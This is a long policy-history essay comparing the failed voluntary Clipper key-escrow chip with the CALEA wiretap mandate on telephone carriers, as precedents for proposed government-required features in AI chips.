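# Why the Clipper chip failed in the market while CALEA was imposed on telephone carriers, and which of the two AI hardware mandates resemble

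## What Clipper and CALEA were meant to do

The Clipper chip and the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) were two attempts by the US government, in 1993 and 1994, to keep wiretaps working as telephone technology changed. The Clipper chip was a tamper-resistant encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain with legal authority. Buying it was voluntary, and almost nobody outside government did. CALEA was a law that required telephone carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps, and the carriers did install the necessary equipment, slowly and with public money. Some policymakers now want AI chips to contain functions the government chooses, such as a way to check which country a chip is in. The two telephone programmes are the obvious precedents, but they suggest opposite outcomes for such a requirement.

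### A wiretap around 1990

For most of the telephone's history, tapping a telephone meant physically connecting to its line. A pair of copper wires ran from each telephone to a switch, the exchange equipment that routes calls by connecting one line to another. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, explains that officers fixed alligator clips to the terminals of the suspect's line and listened. The method was much the same across the country because AT&T controlled much of the network and the other companies largely followed its standards.

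Getting legal permission took more effort. Under a 1968 statute usually known as Title III, federal investigators needed the approval of a senior Justice Department official before they could apply to a judge. The application had to show probable cause, concern one of a list of serious felonies, and explain why ordinary investigative methods would fail or be too dangerous. An order normally ran for 30 days. In practice the judge issued two orders, one authorising the police to listen and another directing the telephone company to help them.

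Soon after the 1968 act took effect, the FBI asked a local telephone company for leased lines and connections to carry out an authorised tap. The company refused, and in 1970 a federal appeals court held that the act gave no power to compel it. Two months later Congress amended the act with little debate, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the CALEA bill. The amendment required a company that received an order to provide whatever information, facilities and technical help the tap needed, and required the government to pay the company's reasonable expenses.

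The amendment required a company to help with wiretaps on its existing network, but left open whether the company also had to design its network so that such help was possible. No court ever decided the question. For about twenty years there was little need for an answer, because copper networks offered plenty of places to tap, and the police and the local telephone monopoly could settle any problems in private.

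### Capturing a call and understanding it

By the early 1990s the FBI had two worries about wiretaps that people often confused. It feared it might not be able to intercept calls, or to understand the ones it did intercept.

The interception problem was that investigators could have a valid order and a willing telephone company and still fail to capture the conversation. In the simplest case, a subscriber on an electronic switch dialled a code to forward incoming calls, and the switch sent them straight to the new number, so a tap on the subscriber's own line picked up nothing. Optical fibre carried many calls in one combined signal, and the *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (U.S. Senate record, 1992) notes that the FBI doubted whether it could pull out a single call. Mobile telephones had no fixed line to tap. After an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T in 1984, a suspect's call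 might also cross several companies' networks. The sensible remedy for much of this was to tap the switch instead of the wire, but the switch then had to be able to copy the call and pass it on.

Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told Congress in March 1994 that an informal survey had found 91 cases in which technology had prevented agencies from fully carrying out an authorised tap or from tracing numbers. Some people still doubted that a problem existed, so the FBI contacted the agencies again and reported 183 cases in April. The largest named category, with 54 cases, involved cellular systems that could handle only a limited number of taps at once. In another 33, agencies could not capture the digits a suspect dialled and the sound of the call simultaneously. Only ten involved call forwarding.

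These numbers call for caution because they count incidents without giving a failure rate, they came from the agencies that wanted the law, and the House Judiciary Committee saw the details only on the understanding that they would not be made public. *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), a summary of testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a more measured account. Agencies could still conduct most court-approved taps, but they reported that some investigations had been delayed and that they had not pursued some orders because of technical problems. Roy Neel, the telephone industry's chief spokesman on the issue, accepted that new services would probably make matters worse. So the interception problem was real by 1994 and likely to grow.

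Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a key, a number that the sender's and receiver's equipment need to scramble and unscramble it. If two people attach encrypting devices to their telephones, even a tap that works perfectly will pick up only noise.

In 1993 the threat encryption posed to police work was mostly a forecast. John Podesta, then an assistant to President Clinton, acknowledged that July that police had historically met very little encryption, largely because it was expensive and hard to use. The administration feared that cheap commercial products would change this. The FBI later used much stronger terms. Freeh's *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (1996), a statement to a Senate committee, described encryption without timely police access as a serious threat to public safety.

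The administration proposed key escrow, which means storing a copy of an encryption key, or the means to rebuild it, with a third party so that the government can decrypt. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the directive behind the Clipper chip, told the Attorney General to find suitable holders for the keys. Under the plan, each chip's key would be split between two databases, and investigators would have to show both custodians their legal authority before they could combine the parts.

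Police could use a stored key only if they had captured the call, and a call tapped inside a switch was unintelligible if the callers had encrypted it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had reviewed Clipper at the government's invitation and supported it, therefore concluded in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (1994) that the country needed both remedies. The administration nevertheless handled encryption and advanced telephone systems separately because, as Podesta put it, they presented different issues.

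Congress also kept the two separate, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote that its CALEA bill did not address Clipper or key escrow. Under the bill, a carrier had to decrypt a customer's call only if the carrier had supplied the encryption and held the information needed to undo it. Otherwise, it could fully comply by giving the police a recording that was still encrypted.

Clipper and CALEA also differed in who had to choose the equipment, which matters for much of what followed. Wiretap functions go into switches that carriers buy and their customers never see, while an escrowed encryption chip goes into a product that somebody has to prefer to the alternatives.

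### From request to mandate

The weakest way for a government to get a feature into equipment that others make and buy is to offer a voluntary product and hope it spreads. The Clipper directive told the Attorney General to "request" that manufacturers install the chip. Podesta said the administration had chosen to encourage the use of key escrow and would not mandate it. In May 1994, Raymond Kammer, a deputy director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency responsible for the federal encryption standard, repeated the point to Congress. According to NIST's account of his testimony, he also ruled out any legislation to restrict encryption inside the United States. That left the government only its influence as a customer and a setter of standards. Private buyers had followed federal purchases before, and officials hoped they would again.

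A condition on an export licence is stronger, because the firm wants something only the government can grant. At the time, US law classed encryption as a munition. A company could sell strong encryption freely at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. Matt Blaze (2011), a former AT&T researcher, judged in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that this rule was enough to discourage companies from putting strong encryption into their products and standards, even as the need for it became plain. Presumably few of them wanted to build one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else.

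But a licence condition binds only the sellers whom the licensing government controls. GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) gives the example of a German company that had a Japanese manufacturer make a high-speed encryption chip for it. US firms could not export such a chip to the German company, but they could buy finished products containing the Japanese-made chip.

The categories overlap in practice. Clipper was voluntary under domestic law, but export controls put some pressure on manufacturers to adopt it. Part of its appeal was the prospect of a licence to export strong encryption, which they had little hope of getting otherwise. Blaze describes this prospect as a carrot that the government held out beside the stick of arms control.

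The strongest instrument is a mandate, a legal duty that a firm must meet whether or not it wants a licence, a contract or another benefit from the government. CALEA was a mandate, and the full title of the U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) refers to a carrier's "duty to cooperate" in interception. A mandate binds every firm in the class the statute defines, but that class can be narrow. CALEA applied chiefly to common carriers, companies that must serve all customers and that the government regulates on that basis, and it excluded internet and e-mail providers.

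The telephone companies had a long record of helping with wiretaps, and the main early dispute, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, was over who would pay. No company would spend its own money on wiretap features unless a law held its competitors to the same requirement. A joint committee of telephone companies and law enforcement agencies was already working on solutions before CALEA passed, but membership was voluntary and nobody could enforce its recommendations. A mandate solved that problem for the companies as well as for the FBI. The encryption market had no such mandate, and a maker that left out key escrow stood to gain customers.

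### What would count as success

Clipper failed and CALEA succeeded, roughly, if success means getting the feature into equipment. That equipment was telephones and computers for Clipper, an encryption chip, and switches for CALEA, a wiretap law. The U.S. landline network had more than 20,000 switches in the mid-1990s.

Installation is weak evidence of use, because police may never use the wiretap software on a switch and an owner may never use an encrypting telephone. With key escrow there are two kinds of use to look for, since customers have to make calls with the device and investigators have to retrieve keys for it.

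Both programmes were meant to give investigators intelligible evidence that they would otherwise have lost. A feature could be installed and used and still fail to do this at an acceptable cost. Podesta conceded that people intent on defeating wiretaps would buy some other form of encryption or add a second layer to Clipper's, but he expected the vast majority of users to choose the government's system. If he was right, Clipper could have become the most popular encryption product in the country and still missed many of the callers the police most wanted to hear.

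Cost was the hardest thing to establish in advance. GAO's *Advanced Communications Technologies Pose Wiretapping Challenges* (1992) found that the FBI had not worked out what the changes it wanted would cost or who would pay for them. In August 1994 a GAO official told Congress that a precise estimate was still virtually impossible. The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same view after its own study, but Congress nevertheless authorised $500 million.

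Besides costing money, a built-in means of listening might give intruders a way in, put off customers, or slow the introduction of new services. The Office of Technology Assessment found no empirical evidence that CALEA would make telephone networks more vulnerable, but it considered the matter uncertain and reported that intruders had already broken into those networks far more often than the public knew.

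According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), CALEA required regular audits of which equipment carriers had brought into compliance and whether the government's payments were reasonable and cost-effective. The required audits did not cover how often the police used what the public had paid for, so any judgment about use has to rest on other evidence.

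There were many telephone carriers in 1995, and their number was rising, but four manufacturers (AT&T, Ericsson, Northern Telecom and Siemens Stromberg-Carlson) made most of the electronic switches. Engineers at these companies could therefore write wiretap software for most of the country's network. Encryption was not concentrated in this way, since researchers had published powerful techniques for years and products were increasingly available worldwide. AI hardware is more like the switches, because a few companies design advanced chips and a few cloud providers, which rent out computing power, operate a large share of them. Does that concentration make a required feature more likely to be installed, used and worth its cost, or did the carriers comply because of a legal duty and public money, which a short list of suppliers cannot replace?

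## Clipper on the market, 1992 to 1996

The government had to win over only one manufacturer to get the Clipper chip into a product. In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a paperback-sized box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base. It digitized speech and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the official federal cipher, which had a public design and 56-bit keys. AT&T already made secure telephones for the government, and one of its engineers, David Maher, had realised that a single signal-processing chip could now handle most of the processing. Each unit cost between $100 and $200 to build, and AT&T first priced it at $1,295. It expected to sell the box to executives at firms facing aggressive foreign competitors.

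Blaze recalls that the government worried criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps, and that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, hurriedly designed a replacement that gave investigators a way in. According to Kalat's *Nervous System*, a short history of the episode, FBI director William Sessions telephoned AT&T's chief executive to ask the company to use the new chip. AT&T agreed on condition that key escrow became a national standard, which would have given it a head start in the market. Kalat adds that Clinton Brooks, the NSA official behind key escrow, had wanted a slow public debate first, but that AT&T's production schedule left no time for one.

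The plan predated the Clinton administration, which announced it. *The Clipper Papers*, an index of documents that the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, lists an FBI memo of 23 December 1992 about using the chip in the second phase of TSD-3600 production. Clinton took office four weeks later. Within a week, officials had briefed George Tenet, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, and on 9 February 1993 the FBI's director sent him the details.

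In *Clipper Encryption*, Sessions (1993) expected AT&T to have built 10,000 units with DES by 1 April. The government would buy 9,000 of them, modified to take the Clipper chip, at about $1,000 each. The main proposed source of the $9 million was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets, which the department could use after giving Congress's appropriations committees 15 days' notice. The price looked low because the FBI was paying about $2,000 for each of its existing secure telephones. Sessions wanted the units for police forces that needed to talk to one another confidentially, especially about drug cases. AT&T quoted the same price with either cipher, so escrow did not raise the government's price per telephone.

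*It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin 1996) explains that the order was also meant to create a market. People who wanted to talk securely to federal agencies would buy the same equipment, others would buy it to talk to those people, and large orders would bring down the price. AT&T unveiled its Clipper model, the TSD-3600-E, when the White House announced the chip in April 1993. The company recalled the DES model, which soon disappeared, so the Clipper telephone never had to compete with its closest rival.

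### How the police would decrypt a call

Every Clipper chip left the factory with a serial number and a permanent 80-bit secret number, its chip key. The two custodians, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, each held a different 80-bit number. Comparing the two bit by bit, and writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched, produced the key. With four-bit numbers, for example, 1011 and 0110 would give the key 1101. A thief who stole only one custodian's number would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key would still be equally likely.

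To make a secure call, the caller dialled as usual and pressed a red button. The two boxes then took about 15 seconds to agree on a session key, an 80-bit number used only for that call. They used a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two machines arrive at the same secret number even if somebody overhears every message between them. Each box displayed four characters computed from the key, and the callers could read these aloud to check that nobody had placed a third machine between the two boxes. Each box passed the key to its Clipper chip, which encrypted the speech with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified.

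Clipper's distinguishing feature was the law enforcement access field, a 128-bit block that each chip sent at the start of a call. To build this field, the chip encrypted the session key with its own chip key, added its serial number and a short check value, then encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call until it received a field that passed its checks.

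Suppose the FBI had a court order to tap one of the callers. Its agents would record the call and feed it to a decrypting machine that held the family key. The machine would remove the outer layer of encryption from the access field and read the serial number, but the session key would still be encrypted with the chip key. The agents would then send the serial number and evidence of their legal authority to both custodians, each of which would release its half of the chip key. The machine could then rebuild the chip key, recover the session key and decrypt the speech. Since both callers used the same session key, the tapped caller's chip key was enough to decrypt both sides.

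With the chip key, agents could also decrypt the suspect's later calls, whoever was on the other end, without going back to the custodians for each one. The machine was supposed to stop decrypting when the court order expired, but NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that somebody had to stop the prototype by hand. Owners who wanted a new chip key after a tap would have had to buy new hardware, because anyone able to change the key could have prevented the police from decrypting calls. Owners also could not get a copy of their key from the custodians.

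In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in the access field that let a user keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. He later judged that key escrow would probably have failed anyway.

### Comments, polls and sales

In July 1993 NIST proposed making the system a federal standard, which agencies could specify when buying equipment, and asked for comments. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts 320 replies, of which 22 came from government bodies, 22 from industry organisations and 276 from individuals. Nearly all the industry organisations and individuals were opposed. The most common complaints concerned trust. Nineteen industry organisations objected that the government had not announced how the escrow system would work, and 15 disliked the secret cipher. Five industry organisations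 and 200 individuals wanted a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption.

The comments did not come from a sample of likely customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties on computer networks, collected and forwarded 225 of them, and more than 80 per cent of the replies from industry and individuals repeated its points. The industry organisations are better evidence because they included large computer companies, whose cooperation the government needed if the chip was to spread beyond a single telephone. Only four of these organisations and 17 individuals made the commercial objection that the standard met no user's need. NIST answered that the standard protected federal information better than DES and let investigators decrypt calls, but decryption benefited the police, and customers would have had to pay for it.

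Public opinion was also unfavourable. Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans, commissioned with CNN, in which two-thirds said the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to tap them. When the pollsters told them about the Clipper chip, 80 per cent opposed it. That figure depends heavily on how the pollsters described the chip, and very few respondents can have been thinking of spending over $1,000 on a telephone attachment. But business customers were hostile too. Information Week's *The Data Security Furor* (1994) found that the plan had infuriated people as different as Wall Street's computer executives and the internet's "cyberpunks".

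NIST approved the standard in February 1994 without addressing most of the objections. Its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies. In June, senators asked whether the government would abandon Clipper if nobody outside government adopted it. NIST replied that the standard should stay in force because it protected federal information without hindering wiretaps. Clipper could meet those aims without any private users, but an encryption system that only officials used would give investigators very little evidence about anyone else.

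AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around the chip. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested because of the Clipper controversy, puts AT&T's sales at 10,000 to 15,000 units by early 1996. Another estimate is about 17,000 by the autumn of 1995. The two estimates conflict, since cumulative sales cannot fall. Both include models without escrow.

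The higher estimate includes 9,000 Clipper models that the FBI bought to get the market started. Most of the other 8,000 or so units were export models with weak encryption that went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries. That leaves fewer than 4,000 units of all types for other buyers, some of them also public bodies. In 1995 AT&T told the journalist Simson Garfinkel, who reviewed the device in *Big Brother Calling* (1995), that its customers were mostly federal, state and local governments.

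Blaze reports in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)* that most of the government's own telephones sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, so few can have carried many calls. The government had bought them to give people outside government a reason to own matching ones, which unused telephones could not do. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them.

NIST estimated that the escrow system, including its custodians, would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Spread over the FBI's 9,000 telephones, the running cost alone comes to nearly $1,800 per telephone per year, more than each telephone cost to buy. A large private market would have made the cost per telephone trivial, but none developed.

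### What the buyer was paying for

Clipper did offer buyers more protection than DES against an eavesdropper who had to try every key. Skipjack's 80-bit keys had about 16 million times as many possible values as DES's 56-bit keys, so the search would take that much longer. This could be a real improvement for a company that feared criminals, competitors or foreign governments but did not mind the FBI having access. Garfinkel recommended the telephone to such customers. NIST similarly told the Senate that the market would depend on whom users saw as a threat.

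The access feature did nothing for buyers. At best it would never affect them, and at worst a corrupt official or a thief with access to both halves of the keys could listen to their calls. Some customers would have accepted that risk in return for a discount or a much better telephone, but AT&T charged the government the same price with or without escrow, and a buyer who wanted stronger encryption had no reason to want the escrow that came with it. AT&T apparently saw that the feature would not help sales. The National Research Council noted that the company's product literature did not feature the Clipper chip, and that customers would have to know enough to ask a salesperson about it. When hackers demonstrated a pair of the telephones at a New York conference in 1994, Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, found no mention of Clipper in the documentation, only a disclaimer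 of responsibility if the government or anyone else tapped the telephone.

Buyers also had to trust a cipher they could not inspect. The government let a small group of outside experts with security clearances examine Skipjack, and they found no serious weakness in the limited time they had. NIST argued that it had to keep the cipher secret because a manufacturer that knew how Skipjack worked could build it into a product without the escrow feature. This reason was sound from the government's point of view, but the secrecy meant that companies could not write their own version. They had to buy chips from Mykotronx, the only approved firm, and NIST did not expect a second supplier to start production until early 1996.

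A secure telephone works only if the person at the other end has a compatible one, so its value depends on how many other people have bought one. A firm with 100 offices that bought a unit for each at the 1995 list price of $1,295 would spend $129,500. If each office made 500 confidential calls a year to customers, banks and lawyers, and one in a hundred of the people it called owned a compatible unit, it could encrypt five of those calls a year. Over five years the whole firm would encrypt 2,500 calls, at a cost of about $52 each. If half of the people it called owned a unit, the cost would fall to about $1 a call.

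Starting with a cheap trial would also work badly for the firm. A hundred offices form 4,950 pairs, but ten offices form only 45. Equipping a tenth of the offices would therefore cost a tenth of the money and protect less than one per cent of the possible connections.

The units are much better value if the firm mainly wants to protect calls between its own offices. If each office makes 500 internal calls a year and every desk that needs a unit has one, the cost is about 50 cents a call, whatever equipment anyone else owns, including the government. The firm can therefore choose any make, provided all its offices use the same one, and it has no reason to choose the one whose keys the government holds. The government's plan relied on customers who needed to match other people's equipment, and those customers would have found hardly anyone to call.

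Federal purchases could have helped contractors and other firms that often spoke to federal agencies in confidence, but only if the agencies unpacked and used the telephones. AT&T also sold a model, the TSD-3600-S, that contained the Clipper chip alongside two ciphers without escrow, so its owner could talk to people with either kind of unit. This made sense for AT&T, but it reduced the pressure on everyone else to buy Clipper.

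Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the chip's initial price as $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed, which added little to the price of a telephone attachment that sold for over $1,000. Cost mattered more for the products that the government hoped would come next. Computers were increasingly able to encrypt in software at almost no extra cost per copy, while Clipper required a separate piece of hardware in every machine. Blaze thinks the market would never have accepted this, even if the government had solved the problems of trust and engineering.

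Free, strong public encryption software, including Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for e-mail and Nautilus and PGPfone for speech, probably did less to cause Clipper's early failure than Crypto Museum claims. In 2021 Craig Jarvis interviewed about a dozen people who had taken part in the policy or the fight against it, and several said PGP was far too hard for ordinary people to use. Jarvis and Martin report in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, thought the agency cared little about amateur programs and much more about what large companies might sell. An executive who decided against a Clipper telephone was unlikely to install Nautilus instead, and most such people kept making unencrypted calls.

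Foreign customers had the clearest reason to refuse Clipper, because the custodians of the keys answered to the US government. The National Research Council considered it highly unlikely that foreign governments would buy Clipper equipment for secure communications. NIST suggested to the Senate that the most likely government customers were technically unsophisticated countries that lacked the resources to make their own encryption and did not see the United States as a main threat. Foreign customers could also buy other products. In June 1993 an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market, at least 48 of which used DES.

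The little that is known of AT&T's sales fits this. The Clipper model was easy to export, but the foreign buyers in the breakdown chose models with much weaker encryption and no American key custodian. Blaze was told that the cipher in the export model was embarrassingly weak even for its short key. The buyers may not have known this, or AT&T's salespeople may have steered them towards the export model, so the sales do not prove that they rejected escrow. The sales do show that some foreigners were willing to pay for a secure telephone, and that Clipper's stronger cipher was not enough to persuade them to buy it.

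An American firm with offices abroad had the same problem. If 30 of the 100 offices in the example were in other countries, their local partners would have to buy equipment that the US government could unlock. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the computer industry's fear of losing foreign markets did more than anything else to end key escrow as a policy, including the later software versions. Baker told them that nobody had examined the claim very closely, and that the companies might have avoided the problem by leaving keys with each customer's own government. That option wasn't open to a buyer in 1994, because Clipper's keys went to two departments in Washington.

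### Would any secure telephone have sold?

Perhaps escrow made little difference, because hardly anyone wanted a secure telephone. The TSD-3600 was expensive, customers had to buy at least two, and it was a nuisance to use. Garfinkel found the sound clear but noticed a delay of about a third of a second in each direction, like an old transatlantic call. The hackers in New York struggled to connect their pair at all, even on good test lines, and the voices were very faint. These defects had little to do with escrow, since the delay and the poor sound came mostly from compressing speech to fit through a slow modem.

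AT&T's other models support this view. Americans could buy the TSD-3600-P, which had no Clipper chip and no escrow, but they bought very few. If escrow alone had been holding back a large group of customers, some of them should have bought the P model. By 1997 no other company had introduced a secure telephone for the mass market, although American law did not prevent companies from selling telephones with strong encryption within the United States.

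It is not a fair test, though. The P model used AT&T's own cipher in place of the well-known DES, so a cautious buyer had to trust the company instead of the government. AT&T had also just recalled one product at the government's request, and many people expected Washington to restrict encryption further. The DES model could have shown how much demand there was, but AT&T withdrew it after doing little more than lending samples to prospective customers. The government's intervention prevented a comparison of the DES and Clipper models on sale together at the same price, which would have shown roughly how much escrow reduced sales.

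An unescrowed TSD-3600 would probably have sold modestly, to banks, oil companies and others willing to spend several thousand dollars to protect their secrets. It is much less likely to have become common enough to trouble the police, at least at that price. Escrow gave those few buyers a reason to hesitate and did nothing to attract the majority, who had little interest in secure telephones. Weak demand therefore explains a good part of Clipper's poor sales, but it does not justify the government's plan, which depended on key escrow spreading through a market that barely existed.

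People did use secure telephones when their employers chose them. By the mid-1990s manufacturers had produced more than 300,000 STU-IIIs, the government's standard secure telephone, at about $1,500 each. They were no cheaper than AT&T's box, but the national security agencies that needed them could equip both ends of the line. Key escrow also did better when the Defense Department chose it for its staff, who did not have to be persuaded to buy it. The NSA put Skipjack and the same escrow arrangement into the Fortezza card, a plug-in device for computers, and by 1995 it had invited bids for 750,000 cards for the department's new messaging network.

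## How CALEA became law, 1991 to 1994

CALEA began as a much broader proposal, and the FBI gave up a good deal of it to get a law. In 1991 the bureau started warning telephone and computer companies that new technology might defeat its wiretaps. In January 1992, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, President George H. W. Bush authorised the Justice Department to seek legislation. Congress did not pass CALEA until October 1994, under a new president and a new FBI director.

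### The drafts of 1992

A first draft of the law was circulating in Congress by March 1992. *The Digital Telephony Proposal by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1992), an Associated Press story reprinted in the hacker magazine Phrack, describes a plan to make telephone companies install the technology needed for official wiretaps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service, could have let the companies raise customers' rates to cover the cost. On 9 March, the campaigning group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and several others wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy. Banisar's *CPSR Response to FBI Proposal* (1992) circulated the letter and urged readers who wanted a public hearing to telephone the Senate.

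In May the FBI (1992) produced a tougher version. It covered every provider of electronic communication services and every operator of a private branch exchange, the small switch that an office or hospital uses for its own extensions. Companies in the public telephone network would have had 18 months to comply, and everyone else three years. All of them would have had to send a suspect's communications to a government monitoring post in real time, wherever the suspect went and whatever features he used. The penalty for wilful violation would have been $10,000 a day, and the draft provided no government money.

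As Banisar pointed out in *May '92 Version of FBI Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), the May draft also removed the FCC's authority to set standards and gave control to the Attorney General, the country's chief law enforcement officer. The Attorney General could also exempt whole classes of company, and the FBI suggested hospital telephone systems as a possible exemption.

No member of Congress sponsored the FBI's draft. In September, 35 companies and organisations published a long set of objections, which Leahy placed in the U.S. Senate record. The signatories included AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, the United States Telephone Association, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). These groups usually had little in common, but the draft was broad enough to threaten all of them. Read literally, it applied to any small business with its own telephone switch and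 to the thousands of personal computers that hobbyists ran as bulletin boards.

The coalition accepted that the FBI was entitled to full cooperation with its wiretaps, but objected to a duty to design networks for wiretapping, which existing law had never imposed. It also warned that criminals might discover the built-in access, and that foreign customers might refuse American equipment if they knew the US government could open a "trap door" in it. The Clipper chip soon faced the same problem with foreign customers.

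Leahy told the Senate that it could not settle the matter in the last days of the session. He promised to work with the Attorney General and the FBI over the following months, but said he had no intention of forcing American businesses to make their computer systems vulnerable. The Clinton administration then took up the cause. The law firm Venable (1994) reported that the administration had formally sent Congress a bill written by FBI lawyers, but that the bill had drawn unfavourable reviews there and had not yet been introduced.

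### Had the FBI proved its need?

The coalition's best argument was that the FBI wanted to rebuild the whole network for very few wiretaps. Federal and state courts authorised only 856 taps on the content of communications in 1991, about one for every 160,000 of the country's more than 138 million telephone lines. The coalition thought spending money on the particular lines the police needed would be cheaper, and it noted that the FBI already had $9 million in its budget for new digital interception equipment.

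There was also little evidence that taps were failing. EFF pointed out that many sites already had digital telephone service, yet William Sessions, then the FBI's director, had told Congress that the bureau had never been unable to carry out a wiretap.

The FBI replied that a count of failed taps would miss the ones investigators never attempted. Applying for a wiretap took a lot of work, and an agent who knew the telephone company could not carry it out had little reason to apply. The explanation accompanying the May draft cited an unnamed network whose limited capacity had been a problem since 1986. For about six years, agencies had to prioritize their taps on it, and some orders were never requested or never carried out.

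This reply was reasonable, but nobody outside law enforcement could check it. The coalition said that the claim about unrequested orders was difficult to evaluate and that there had always been some technical barriers to wiretapping. Sessions's statement was slightly less damaging than it looked, because he was speaking only about the FBI, and state courts had authorised 500 of the 856 taps.

The coalition had claimed that the design of equipment, as opposed to its limited capacity, had caused no actual problems. A survey of incidents that Louis Freeh, Sessions's successor, supplied in 1994 partly supported this, since limited cellular capacity was the largest category. But more capacity would not have solved the 20 listed incidents that involved speed dialling, voice dialling or call waiting, or the 12 in which a provider could not give the police access to voice mail.

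In August 1994 the FBI got support from a more independent source, GAO. Companies told GAO staff about existing and imminent services that would be difficult to tap, although they had not yet received a court order to tap any of them. An association of police technicians reported that police had no means of intercepting cellular telephones for almost two years after the phones were introduced. GAO concluded that action was clearly needed, but neither GAO nor the FBI showed how many investigations a new law would save or that the benefit would justify the cost.

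### The bargain of 1994

The negotiations that produced the act centred on Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, a California Democrat. Their subcommittees held a joint hearing on 18 March 1994, before there was a bill. Freeh and a district attorney testified, as did Roy Neel for the telephone companies and Jerry Berman for EFF and a working group of computer and communications companies and public interest organisations. The telephone companies had already moved some way towards the FBI's position. In a letter dated 1 March, the Bell company executive who chaired their joint committee with law enforcement wrote that the committee now recognised the problems and could start developing solutions.

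The 9 August print of the House bill lists Edwards and Henry Hyde as its sponsors (U.S. Congress, 1994). Leahy sponsored the Senate version. Freeh, Neel and Berman testified again on 11 August, this time with GAO and the head of the cellular telephone association.

The most important change was that the new bill applied to common carriers, the part of the network where, according to the House Judiciary Committee, the police had always served most of their surveillance orders. The committee wrote that earlier proposals had covered every business and institution in the country, and that this was neither practical nor necessary for law enforcement. The new bill exempted "information services", including e-mail, online services and internet providers. It also exempted private branch exchanges, bank networks and links that only joined one carrier to another.

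The committee named Prodigy, Lotus Notes, Microsoft Mail and AT&T's EasyLink as examples of exempt services. The companies behind all four had signed the objections of 1992. The exemption gave the computer companies most of what they wanted and probably did more than any other concession to break up the opposition. AT&T still had to worry about its telephone business, and the telephone companies were left to bargain mainly over money and standards.

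The FBI gave up a lot here but kept the right to tap exempt services. Their owners still had to help with wiretap orders, but they did not have to design their systems to make taps possible. The FCC could extend the design requirement to a new service if the service replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service and the extension was in the public interest. That clause mattered little in 1994, when few people had an alternative to the telephone.

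Civil liberties groups obtained some new limits on surveillance. The bill gave legal protection to cordless telephones and wireless data, as a privacy task force assembled by Leahy in 1990 had recommended. It also required investigators to get a court order, instead of issuing their own subpoena, to obtain the addresses on a person's e-mail. They could not use their authority for a pen register, a device that records the numbers a telephone dials, to track a caller's location. Freeh supported these additions in his testimony. They were somewhat inconvenient for the FBI, but they made it easier for Leahy and Edwards to present the bill as more than a simple expansion of police power.

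The last dispute was over who would pay for wiretap functions in new equipment. Under the version the House Judiciary Committee approved on 29 September, the government would pay to modify existing equipment, but carriers would pay most of the later costs. Edwards and another Democrat, Rick Boucher, warned in the committee's report that this could put a significant share of the cost on the telephone industry. They described a compromise, worked out by industry representatives, EFF and the staff of another House committee, in which the FCC would decide disputes over the cost of new equipment. The FBI, the telephone association, EFF and Berman's working group had accepted it in principle. The two congressmen did not say whether every member of the working group agreed, so their account is weaker evidence that civil liberties groups in general accepted the compromise than that EFF did.

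Congress passed the bill late on 7 October 1994 (EFF 1994). Clinton signed it on 25 October, and carriers had four years from that date to comply.

### What the act required

Section 103 of the act required carriers to have four capabilities. When the police had an order to tap a subscriber, the carrier had to be able to isolate that subscriber's calls and let the police intercept them. It had to provide the numbers the subscriber dialled and the numbers of incoming callers, if this information was reasonably available. It had to deliver the calls and the numbers in a form that the police could send over their own leased lines to a place outside the carrier's premises. Finally, it had to do all this without alerting the subscriber, disturbing the service or exposing other people's calls.

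If a mobile subscriber moved into another company's area and the first carrier lost access to the call, that carrier only had to ensure police could find out which company had taken over. The House Judiciary Committee described the four requirements as "both a floor and a ceiling". Freeh had testified that the FBI wanted no more access than it had in the past, and the committee told the industry and the FCC to interpret the requirements narrowly.

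Only an employee of the carrier could activate a wiretap inside the carrier's switch, and only under a court order or other lawful authority. This limited the remote police access that had alarmed critics of the 1992 draft, although the police could still listen from a distance once the tap was running.

The act also barred law enforcement agencies from requiring a specific design or forbidding a carrier or manufacturer to adopt a new service. The original proposals would have banned any service that the police could not tap. Under the final act, a court could order a company to comply only if the police had no other reasonable way to carry out the interception, and if compliance was reasonably achievable with available technology or would have been if the company had acted in time. A carrier could still sell a new service that failed the second condition.

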